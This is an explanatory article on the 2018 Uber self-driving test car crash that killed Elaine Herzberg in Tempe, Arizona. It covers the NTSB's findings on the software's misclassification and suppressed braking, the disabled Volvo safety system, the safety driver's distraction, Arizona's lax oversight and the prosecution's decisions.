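# The 2018 Uber self-driving test vehicle death in Tempe, Arizona, and its effect on funding and expectations for autonomous driving

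## Self-driving tests on public roads before March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it. This was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian.

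The self-driving industry grew more cautious in the years after the crash, and the crash is one obvious explanation. Another is that driving proved harder to automate than companies had expected, in which case much of the caution would have come anyway. Distinguishing between these explanations depends partly on what was already happening before the crash at Uber and in Arizona, which had invited the company to test its cars there.

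### How the cars worked

An automated driving system (ADS) is the set of sensors, computers and software that does all the driving while it is switched on. Uber's system is one of the few described publicly in such detail, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot make rules, examined it part by part. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle with eight radars, eleven cameras and a roof-mounted lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The lidar covered the full circle around the car, out to more than 100 metres.

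Before the ADS could drive a route, Uber's staff drove it by hand while the sensors recorded it, and the company turned the recordings into a detailed map of curbs, lane markings, signs and buildings. The ADS would start only on a mapped route. It used the route as its initial plan and revised the plan as the car moved. The software detected objects in the sensor data, worked out their speed and heading, and classified them as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". Then it predicted where they would go. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along the lane, so the software combined that likely goal with the vehicle's previous locations to project several possible paths. If one of them crossed the car's own path, the software changed the plan, usually by slowing or steering gently and sometimes, within limits that Uber had set, by braking hard.

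Each step depends on the one before it. If the software mislabels an object, it may also predict the object's path incorrectly, and good brakes don't help if the software predicts that the road ahead will be clear.

Uber expected mistakes of this kind from an unfinished system, so it put a safety driver (the NTSB's term is "vehicle operator") in each car. Safety drivers had to watch both the road and the ADS, keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency, when they were the main protection for everyone else on the road. They also logged unusual events on a tablet.

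Companies tested on public roads because the software had to handle ordinary traffic, including situations that nobody would think to stage on a closed track. Uber used its centre in Tempe to test the ADS and collect data for improving it, and by March 2018 the company's cars had driven the route on which Herzberg died about 50,000 times. Any unfinished product has faults, as the NTSB acknowledged, but some of the ADS's faults would appear on public roads, so the developer had to plan for them.

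SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, a human drives and the machine assists. Tesla's Autopilot is one such driver-assistance system. From Level 3 up, the machine drives, but at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs nobody standing by, but only within a mapped area and under set conditions. A taxi business that uses such cars is a limited-area driverless service. At Level 5, or full autonomy, a car can drive anywhere a person could, with nobody standing by.

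Level 4 automation falls far short of Level 5. A company could open a Level 4 service in one dry, flat suburb while Level 5, or full autonomy, remained a research problem. Before the crash, many executives named a year for "self-driving cars", but those forecasts are too vague to check unless they specified which level they meant. The NTSB judged that Uber intended its system to be Level 4. In the Tempe area, the company allowed it to drive only on mapped routes, at up to 45 miles per hour, and kept it off highways and out of heavy rain and snow.

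### Why Uber wanted cars without drivers

Uber began in 2009 as a service that matched riders with drivers, who kept a share of every fare. Six days after Herzberg's death, Morris (2018) wrote in Fortune's *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that the company was losing money on a scale with few historical parallels. Self-driving cars would remove the drivers' pay, and many observers thought Uber's future depended on such cars. Uber had been open about this aim, and in 2015 IEEE Spectrum's *Uber Could Be First to Test Completely Driverless Cars in Public* reported that the company wanted to eliminate human drivers.

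Uber would save on drivers' wages only once its cars could run without safety drivers. During testing, it paid for safety drivers as well as sensors and computers, so it had a financial reason to finish testing quickly.

Uber built its self-driving programme quickly. It set up the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) in 2015 to develop the cars. The group was based in Pittsburgh, where Uber partnered with Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory. Uber then hired away the laboratory's director and a third of its top scientists, according to a Motherboard article quoted in Planetizen's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Leave Hometown for Warmer, and Friendlier Climates*. It began testing on Pittsburgh's streets in September 2016. By the time of the crash, the group had more than 1,000 staff in five cities, and Tempe alone had 40 test cars and 254 safety drivers. For a while, the public could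 ride in the cars for free. Uber ended the rides in November 2017 to concentrate on development, but it still planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to New York Times reporting that Morris cited.

Uber's cars were not close to ready. In December 2016, people in San Francisco saw them run red lights. Uber blamed a safety driver, but two months later it emerged that the automated driving system was at fault. The Times also obtained figures for how far the cars travelled before a human had to step in, which the Phoenix television station 12 News repeated after the crash. Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, averaged 5,600 miles, while Uber's cars in Arizona were falling short of a target of 13 miles. The exact ratio is unreliable because companies may count interventions differently and they drive on different streets, but a gap of more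 than 400 to one would still be large even if the counts were quite inaccurate.

Waymo also sued Uber over trade secrets. Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving project, had left to found a start-up, Otto, which Uber bought in 2016. Waymo alleged that he took nearly 10 gigabytes of technical files when he left, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Waymo reach settlement over allegedly stolen self-driving tech* (2018). Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017. The trial began on 5 February 2018 and ended in a settlement four days later, before the fifth day's hearing. Korosec's *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet’s Waymo Unit* (2018) reported that Uber gave up 0.34% of its equity, worth about $245 million at the company's $72 billion valuation, and promised to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's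 chief executive, denied that any trade secrets had reached the company but conceded that a couple of Waymo employees might have left with Google files.

### Arizona's welcome

Arizona officials wanted the investment, and they also supported self-driving vehicles on safety grounds. In 2016 the state's transportation department, ADOT, wrote that the vehicles could "virtually eliminate crashes", which were then killing about 900 people a year in the state.

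Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, opened the state's roads to self-driving tests on 25 August 2015 with an executive order requiring state agencies to support testing. CBS News' *Arizona's relationship with Uber under scrutiny* reported that Ducey held a press conference with Uber the same day to announce the company's $25,000 gift to the University of Arizona. The order had few requirements. Test drivers needed an ordinary licence and the company needed proof that it could pay for damage, but nobody had to apply for permission.

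After the crash, Ducey's office maintained that the order had required an operator behind every wheel. The NTSB read it as requiring only that someone be able to direct the vehicle if necessary, from inside it or elsewhere. IEEE Spectrum quoted the order in 2015 as covering pilot programmes "regardless of whether the operator is physically present in the vehicle", which fits the NTSB's reading much better. Other states that permitted tests at the time all required a human in the driver's seat.

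The order also created an oversight committee of nine people, most of them from state agencies. Its first meeting, on 15 August 2016, lasted 42 minutes, according to *Governor's Office*, a report by the local television station ABC15. The committee met again that October but kept no minutes, and it held no formal meeting after that. 12 News counted only one meeting, possibly because the committee's official page, ADOT's *Arizona Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee*, has documents only for the one in August. The governor's office told ABC15 that the committee had fulfilled its purpose by reviewing the order and the federal guidelines.

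Uber started testing in Arizona the same August. Beforehand, one of its executives emailed the governor's staff to ask for a "discreet" contact in the Phoenix police. The Guardian, which obtained the emails, took this as a sign that the state and the company had kept the tests quiet. Ducey's spokesman called secret testing "categorically false" and pointed to news stories from 2016. 12 News took a better position between the two. The station said everyone knew the cars were there, but hardly anyone outside the companies knew how good they were because Arizona required no reports on their performance.

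In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars, Fortune (2016) reported. Uber had been running them in San Francisco without a state testing permit, arguing that a car with a safety driver inside did not count as autonomous under state law. Governor Ducey, who had been advertising Arizona to Uber on Twitter, welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads", in a statement carried by the broadcaster VOA. A lorry delivered three of the Volvos to the Arizona Capitol for publicity. ADOT promoted the state in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) by saying there were "no special permits or licensing required".

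In September 2017, Matthew Clark, the chair of Arizona's oversight committee, told Canadian senators that people in the industry and the public believed self-driving technology would cause an accident sooner or later (hearing transcript, Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2017). Arizona was still working out how it would respond.

Five months after that hearing, on 1 March 2018, Ducey signed a second order. The governor's chief of staff said in KJZZ's *Gov. Ducey Sets New Rules Of The Road For Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) that only one or two companies had been active on any scale in 2015. By 2018 there were hundreds of test cars in the state, and Waymo was running some with nobody behind the wheel. Local reporters interpreted the new order differently. Randazzo (2018), in *Gov. Ducey*, saw it as a move to keep Arizona the most permissive state in the country, while Phoenix New Times' *New Rules*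 described it as the end of an unfettered era.

Both descriptions are fair, because the order treated two kinds of test differently. A company testing cars with nobody inside had to send ADOT a written statement that the vehicles met federal safety standards or had an exemption, could bring themselves to a safe state if the automated driving system failed, and were registered and insured. ADOT had no process for verifying these statements. A company with a person in the car only had to obey existing law. Uber used safety drivers, so it filed nothing and continued testing as before.

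### The trouble with before and after

The usual before-and-after comparisons of polls, investment totals and companies' launch dates cannot isolate the effect of the crash on 18 March 2018, because other events around that time could also have affected those figures. Uber had settled with Waymo five weeks earlier, and Arizona had rewritten its rules seventeen days earlier. A few days before Herzberg's death, another Uber car in self-driving mode collided with a vehicle in Pittsburgh. In April, California extended its testing rules to cars with no driver inside.

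Ducey signed the order with the new conditions before the crash, so the crash did not prompt them. The measure he signed afterwards, in October 2018, set up a research institute. A later Phoenix New Times article, *Phoenix may get Tesla robotaxis an expert calls ‘completely defective’*, wrongly says he signed an order with more regulations shortly after the crash.

Trends already under way can make the crash's effect look larger or smaller than it was. The crash led Uber to close its Tempe operation in May 2018, which ended its plan for a service there by December. But the cars had needed human help more often than once every 13 miles, so a service without safety drivers was probably a long way off even without the crash. Conversely, growing investment in an industry can hide the effect of a disaster, since investment might have grown faster without it.

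Comparisons with companies or places that were less affected can help show what the crash changed, as can the reasons people gave at the time. But a company that is behind schedule has a motive to blame the crash, because announcing a pause for safety is easier than admitting that its software does not work yet.

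## The crash investigation: why the car did not stop

Elaine Herzberg started across North Mill Avenue from its landscaped median, walking east, which was left to right from the car's position. The median had a brick path that looked like a walkway and signs directing pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet north. It was just before 10 p.m., the road was dry, and most of the street lights were working. The car was heading north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph.

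NTSB investigators found no defects in the car's brakes, lights or tyres, and the automated driving system (ADS) logged no sensor failures during the trip. The radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, far enough for the car to stop with gentle braking. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, close to the limit of its range. The NTSB named the safety driver's looking down as the probable cause of the crash, but the ADS had more than five seconds of sensor data on a person crossing an open road.

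### The last ten seconds

Uber gave investigators the ADS's records and played back the sensor data for them. The investigators used both to build a timeline, which appeared in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* and, with more exact speeds, in the final report. In the table, "other" is the software's label for an unknown object, and the left lane is the one next to the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Events |
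|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | – | – | Car speeds up as the speed limit rises |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Software treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | Label changes, history lost |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | North along the left lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between static and left lane | History lost at each change |
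| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | Label changes, history lost |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | North along the left lane | – |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown |
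| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Safety driver turns the wheel, which switches off the ADS |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car lost some speed before it hit Herzberg, mostly because the ADS had begun to slow down for a right turn at the next junction on its route. The NTSB could not tell whether the gradual slowdown that the ADS planned 0.2 seconds before impact ever took effect.

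Many accounts of the crash use slightly different numbers because they rely on the NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018. That report stated that the system first detected the pedestrian about 6 seconds before impact and recognized an emergency at 1.3 seconds. It also listed the system's labels for her in a different order: unknown object, vehicle, bicycle.

The car had two automatic braking systems, and Volvo's was off. Uber's own software could brake quite hard, but only under conditions that this crash did not meet, and an alert sounded a fifth of a second before impact. These details correct earlier accounts. Uber had told investigators that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and the preliminary findings included a statement that the system was not designed to alert the driver. Fortune (2018) therefore reported that the car's automatic braking system had been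 off.

### Labels and predicted paths

The ADS predicted each object's path from its earlier positions, or tracking history, and the likely goal that went with its label. The goal for a bicycle in a traffic lane, as for a vehicle, was normally to continue along the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay where it was. The software considered such an object a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

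The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. At 4.2 seconds before impact, for example, Herzberg's label changed from "other" to "vehicle". With no history for this vehicle, the software predicted that it would stay still. By 3.9 seconds, the software had a little history and predicted that the vehicle would drive north in the left lane. Then the label changed again, and the software went back to predicting that the object would stay still.

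Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore kept switching between two wrong predictions, that she was standing still and that she was travelling up the road beside the car. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. The discarded positions would have shown her moving steadily sideways, towards the car's lane.

The static prediction also led the software, 1.5 seconds before impact, to plan a path to the right of Herzberg, who was by then partly in the car's lane. She was walking to the right, so the car would have steered towards where she was going. At 1.2 seconds the software dropped this plan because it relabelled her as a bicycle and predicted that the bicycle would be in the car's lane, which left no room to steer around it. The software still had not predicted that she was crossing the road, and it detected the emergency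 because she was already in the way.

The software also assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, because Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross there. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed and direction, but only if it continuously labelled the person a pedestrian. A stable, correct label might therefore have saved Herzberg, even without the goal.

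Some coverage overstated this limitation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's wording is partly to blame, since one passage of the final report attributes the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk. Elsewhere, though, the NTSB is clear that the software could identify pedestrians but did not account for the possibility that they might cross mid-block.

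Uber's software was not built to anticipate jaywalkers, although the company had good reason to expect them. Its training for safety drivers included motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely met real ones during tests.

The problem is not unique to Uber. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulated driving test in which Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of 14 scenarios. The system avoided people on crosswalks but failed to recognise that people elsewhere meant to cross, and it braked only when it was very close to them. Autoware is not a commercial robotaxi, so the result is weak evidence of how the best cars now in service perform. But it suggests that a team could run into this problem even if it did not rush as Uber did.

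### Why Uber held back the brakes

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking that exceeded either of two limits. The first was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity. The second was a limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, of 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³), which is a change in deceleration of 5 m/s² each second.

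The system then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression." During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the safety driver had a chance to take over. The driver got no alert when the second began, although IEEE Spectrum reported otherwise, and so had to notice the danger unaided.

If the hazard was still there after a second, the software calculated whether braking within its limits could prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

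Either rule alone would have prevented hard braking in Tempe. Without action suppression, the software would have found 1.2 seconds before impact that it could not avoid Herzberg within its limits, and would have sounded the alert and begun the gradual slowdown one second earlier than it did. Without the rule against braking to soften an impact, the software would still have waited until 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from her.

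Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, in which the software would detect a hazard that wasn't there and the car might brake violently or swerve in ordinary traffic. A driver behind could not anticipate such a stop. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Those figures make the fear understandable, but they don't show how many of the 25 followed a sudden stop rather than, for example, a wait at a traffic light.

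Business Insider spoke to seven current and former Uber employees and read internal emails for a November 2018 report. Engineers said that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects, and that the car would then stop or call for help. Uber denied this, saying its cars stopped only for actual branches in the road.

In November 2017, several engineers emailed colleagues that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They wrote that such moves were risky if other drivers were not paying attention, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". They expected the safety driver to deal with real threats. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

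Employees also suggested a less respectable motive for reducing sudden braking, which was to make demonstration rides smoother. Uber's managers were planning a ride for Dara Khosrowshahi, the new chief executive, and feared that he might cancel the programme. Two days before the engineers' email, the product team had set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration at the end of the year. The timing suggests that the demonstrations may have played a part, but the engineers gave safety as their reason, which matches what Uber later told the NTSB. Reducing sudden braking would have helped with both false alarms and demonstrations, and it is unclear from the emails which mattered more.

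Some trade-off between preventing false alarms and braking in time is hard to avoid. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) presents a method that keeps false alarms rare by usually waiting for several urgent sensor readings in a row before braking. In simulations, the method missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts with a vehicle braking ahead. But when something crossed the car's path, it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, or about 76%. A pedestrian is narrow, and the readings became urgent only when the gap was already small.

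Uber's decision to tolerate some missed hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms was defensible in principle, and the NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre might be reasonable in an unfinished system. But it criticised Uber for also designing the system not to brake when an impact was unavoidable, and for having too few other safeguards to protect people if the safety driver failed.

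### Was 1.2 seconds enough?

When the preliminary findings came out, MIT Technology Review noted that they did not show whether braking 1.3 seconds before impact would have prevented the crash. The speeds in the final timeline are exact enough to estimate this roughly.

At 1.2 seconds the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and it covered about 22 metres before it hit Herzberg. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a steady rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At Uber's limit of 7 m/s², that is 19.3² ÷ 14, or about 27 metres. The car would not have stopped in time. (Rounding the speed to a constant 44 mph gives 24 metres available and 28 needed, with the same result.)

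The car would have hit her at about 17 mph, though, instead of 39 mph. That estimate comes from the formula for a car's speed after braking over a distance *d*, which is the square root of *v*² − 2*ad*, where *v* is the initial speed and *a* is the deceleration. Because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, the slower impact would have involved about a fifth of the energy.

That figure assumes full braking from the first instant, which Uber's limit on jerk ruled out. At 5 m/s³, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², longer than the time left before impact. If the car had not already been braking, it would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. It was slowing gently for the turn, which lowers the estimate to about 31 mph. So removing action suppression and letting the software brake for an unavoidable impact would have achieved fairly little unless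 Uber had also relaxed the limit on jerk.

Uber had chosen these limits, and the car itself could brake harder. Tempe police calculated from tests at the site that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop, just less than the 22 available. That margin is too small to rely on, since brakes take time to reach full force. With a delay of a fifth of a second, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph.

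The main technical failure was the software's prediction of Herzberg's path, although Uber's braking rules made the outcome worse. Earlier recognition would have helped far more than stronger braking. Even within Uber's braking limits, the car could stop from 44.6 mph in about 42 metres, and it was that far from Herzberg roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. The radar had first detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. If the software had predicted her path correctly at any point between those times, the car could have stopped without exceeding either limit, and there would have been no emergency to trigger action suppression.

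### The Volvo system that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes automatically. City Safety was off whenever Uber's automated driving system was driving. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB it was off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not prioritize one system over the other if both sent a command.

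Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of Herzberg's crossing, with different walking speeds and angles. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun to brake 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

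City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software identified the emergency. The large difference in outcome came from what each system did next.

Volvo's results are probably somewhat optimistic. Its engineers assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. City Safety was also near its limits. It could respond to pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster. It could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist, which would have left the car moving at about 14 to 16 mph. This is hard to reconcile with the impacts at less than 10 mph in Volvo's results.

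However, physical tests support the general conclusion. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The European safety programme Euro NCAP had tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, and it avoided an adult dummy crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. It also found that in some respects Uber's system was worse at avoiding collisions than the one it replaced.

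### What Uber changed

By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had changed each of these parts of the system. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber shortened action suppression in steps, then removed it. The car could brake hard to soften an impact it could not avoid, and Uber raised the limit on jerk from 5 to 20 m/s³. With the new limit and the same maximum braking, a car that began to brake 1.2 seconds before the Tempe impact would have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph instead of 35.

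Volvo's City Safety braking system also stayed on. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system should control the brakes. The companies had treated the two systems as incompatible before the crash, but they resolved the radar and braking conflicts in nine months.

At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to avoid her easily.

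The simulation result is plausible because keeping the tracking history fixes the most harmful fault. But it is weak evidence of how the system would handle another unusual pedestrian, because Uber ran the simulation itself, on a scenario its engineers had had six months to study.

The changes may also have brought back some of the false alarms that Uber had feared. The company reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking, but it was now testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with a limit of 45 mph in Tempe.

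According to the NTSB, Uber had already been planning some technical and operational changes before the crash in March 2018, and it introduced them together with those that came out of the investigation and its own reviews. The software would therefore have improved somewhat even without the crash, though perhaps not soon enough to prevent a similar one.

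## Who was held responsible, and which rules changed

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, is the only person who has been convicted of a crime over Elaine Herzberg's death. She was 44 at the time of the crash and had worked for Uber for nine months. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The NTSB listed Vasquez's conduct first among the causes, but most of the failings it identified were Uber's, and it also criticised the state of Arizona.

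### How the NTSB ranked the causes

In November 2019 the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures at Uber ATG: poor risk assessment procedures, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and weak safeguards against driver inattention. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

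The NTSB does not assign fault, so this ranking is not a legal verdict. Federal law also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

The evidence about Vasquez came mainly from a camera facing the driver's seat. She spent about a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. When the car passed the same part of Mill Avenue earlier in the trip, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. Vasquez told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and she had been using the car's tablet. But the tablet recorded no activity at that point, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

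An attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg, as the NTSB concluded. The car came out of a long curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and drivers in a curve tend not to look beyond their own lane. The NTSB calculated that a driver who spotted Herzberg at the end of the curve would have had 1.9 seconds to begin full braking. That figure seems too low. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time left before impact, but a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as a car that keeps its speed. The car was 74 metres from Herzberg and needed about 21 metres to stop, so at 44 mph the driver would have had about 2.7 seconds to begin braking. American highway engineers usually allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and brake, a deliberately generous figure.

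Herzberg's responsibility is harder to judge. Arizona law required her to give way, and the NTSB found enough methamphetamine in her blood to strongly indicate impairment. But it could not tell whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down, and said only that drugs had "possibly" affected her judgement. The median also had a brick path that could suggest a place to cross. The two nearest signs against crossing faced the road, so a person stepping off the median would apparently have seen their backs. After the crash, the city made the signs double-sided and replaced the path with rocks.

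Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, anticipated the complaint that mentioning Herzberg's drug use was victim-blaming, and replied in a separate statement that everyone has some responsibility for their own safety. That is reasonable, but a company testing cars in a city has to expect some pedestrians to be drunk, drugged or careless. Landsberg himself noted that about 40% of pedestrians killed on the road are under the influence of alcohol.

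### How Uber supervised its drivers

Uber ATG had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, had that duty as well, so the same person had to keep the cars running and decide when running them was too dangerous.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and that using one person per car let it put more cars on the road. Vasquez started training as the second person and switched to working alone on 25 October 2017.

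The change gave the driver a new reason to look away from the road, since the tablet was on the dashboard. It also removed a colleague who could help watch the road and, as the NTSB pointed out, remind the driver of their duties. Of all Uber's management decisions, this one probably contributed most directly to Herzberg's death, because few people would stream a television programme for 40 minutes with a colleague beside them.

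Uber could have caught drivers using their phones, because it had a camera pointed at each of them. But managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against phone use. With so few checks, the true number was probably much higher. The penalty under Uber's written policy was dismissal, but the company fired only nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

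Uber was just as lax about drug tests. Its policy required them before hiring, at random and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one. Her supervisor reached the scene soon after the crash but did not ask her to take one. The NTSB found no sign that drugs had impaired her, but it cited the missing tests as evidence that Uber did not enforce its own rules.

Executives had also received a warning from inside the company. On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager who had worked on Uber's self-driving trucks, emailed several of them that test cars had been damaged almost every other day in February and that some safety drivers had not been properly vetted or trained. He recommended a much smaller fleet and a return to two people per car. The Information, a technology news site, published the email's contents in December 2018.

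The email shows that an experienced employee could see the test programme's main weaknesses before the crash. Executives might not have prevented the crash by acting on the email, because five days was little time to reorganise the programme.

### Automation complacency and the case for blaming the driver

Automation complacency is the decline in a person's attention while supervising a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB cited studies that found this decline in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. The agency had also found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. Because people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, a self-driving car can become more dangerous to test as it improves, if the supervisor's attention declines faster than the car's error rate.

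The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency, and Landsberg pointed to the 73 trips on which nothing had gone badly wrong, but complacency only partly explains her behaviour. The television programme was playing for the whole trip, so her attention did not gradually fade during a long, dull drive. Uber's cars also needed help often. In Arizona they averaged less than 13 miles between human interventions, and the test route was 11.2 miles long. If most of those interventions were minor, as they may have been, she could still have learned over months of uneventful driving to expect the car to cope. Or she may have expected that nobody would check the recordings. Reviewing them regularly would have helped in either case.

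Some critics objected to blaming Vasquez at all. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of an impact. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, questions whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly in such a situation.

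Vasquez had to watch the road all the time because she was testing an unfinished system. The article classifies the car as Level 3 rather than the Level 4 that Uber intended, but the levels describe how a finished system should work, so neither determines what she was required to do. An attentive driver would have had between two and three seconds to respond, so she did not need to react instantly.

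The critics are more convincing when they argue that hardly anyone can supervise a self-driving car attentively for hours. Uber let its drivers drive for up to 4.5 hours before a compulsory break. The NTSB accepted that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation, and Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable". If a company can predict that some of its drivers will stop watching, it is responsible for planning for that. Vasquez was still responsible for breaking a rule that she knew and that covered a danger she had trained to prevent.

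When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber did not have to develop new technology for either measure, since it had used two-person crews until five months before the crash and bought the cameras from another company.

### The police, the prosecutors and the guilty plea

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. She had seen video from the car, which made the road look darker than it was. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that the street lights lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her.

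On 22 March the police tested visibility at the site. An officer in dark clothes stood with a bicycle at points along Herzberg's likely path, while another drove the Uber car towards the bicycle at 5 mph. The driver could see the officer with the bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. In a report released that June, the police concluded that the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if Vasquez had been watching the road.

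The test was good evidence about the lighting but much weaker evidence of when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg. The officer drove at about a ninth of the speed of Uber's car and knew that someone was standing in the road. The NTSB noted that the test did not reproduce the positions of the car and the pedestrian. The agency's own calculation, which allowed for the curve, is a better basis for judging Vasquez.

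Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because they had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney, wrote that the video of the collision probably did not show accurately how it had looked. She wanted an expert to work out what a person in the driver's seat should have seen, and when. In the same letter she found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not explain why. She sent the case back to Maricopa County.

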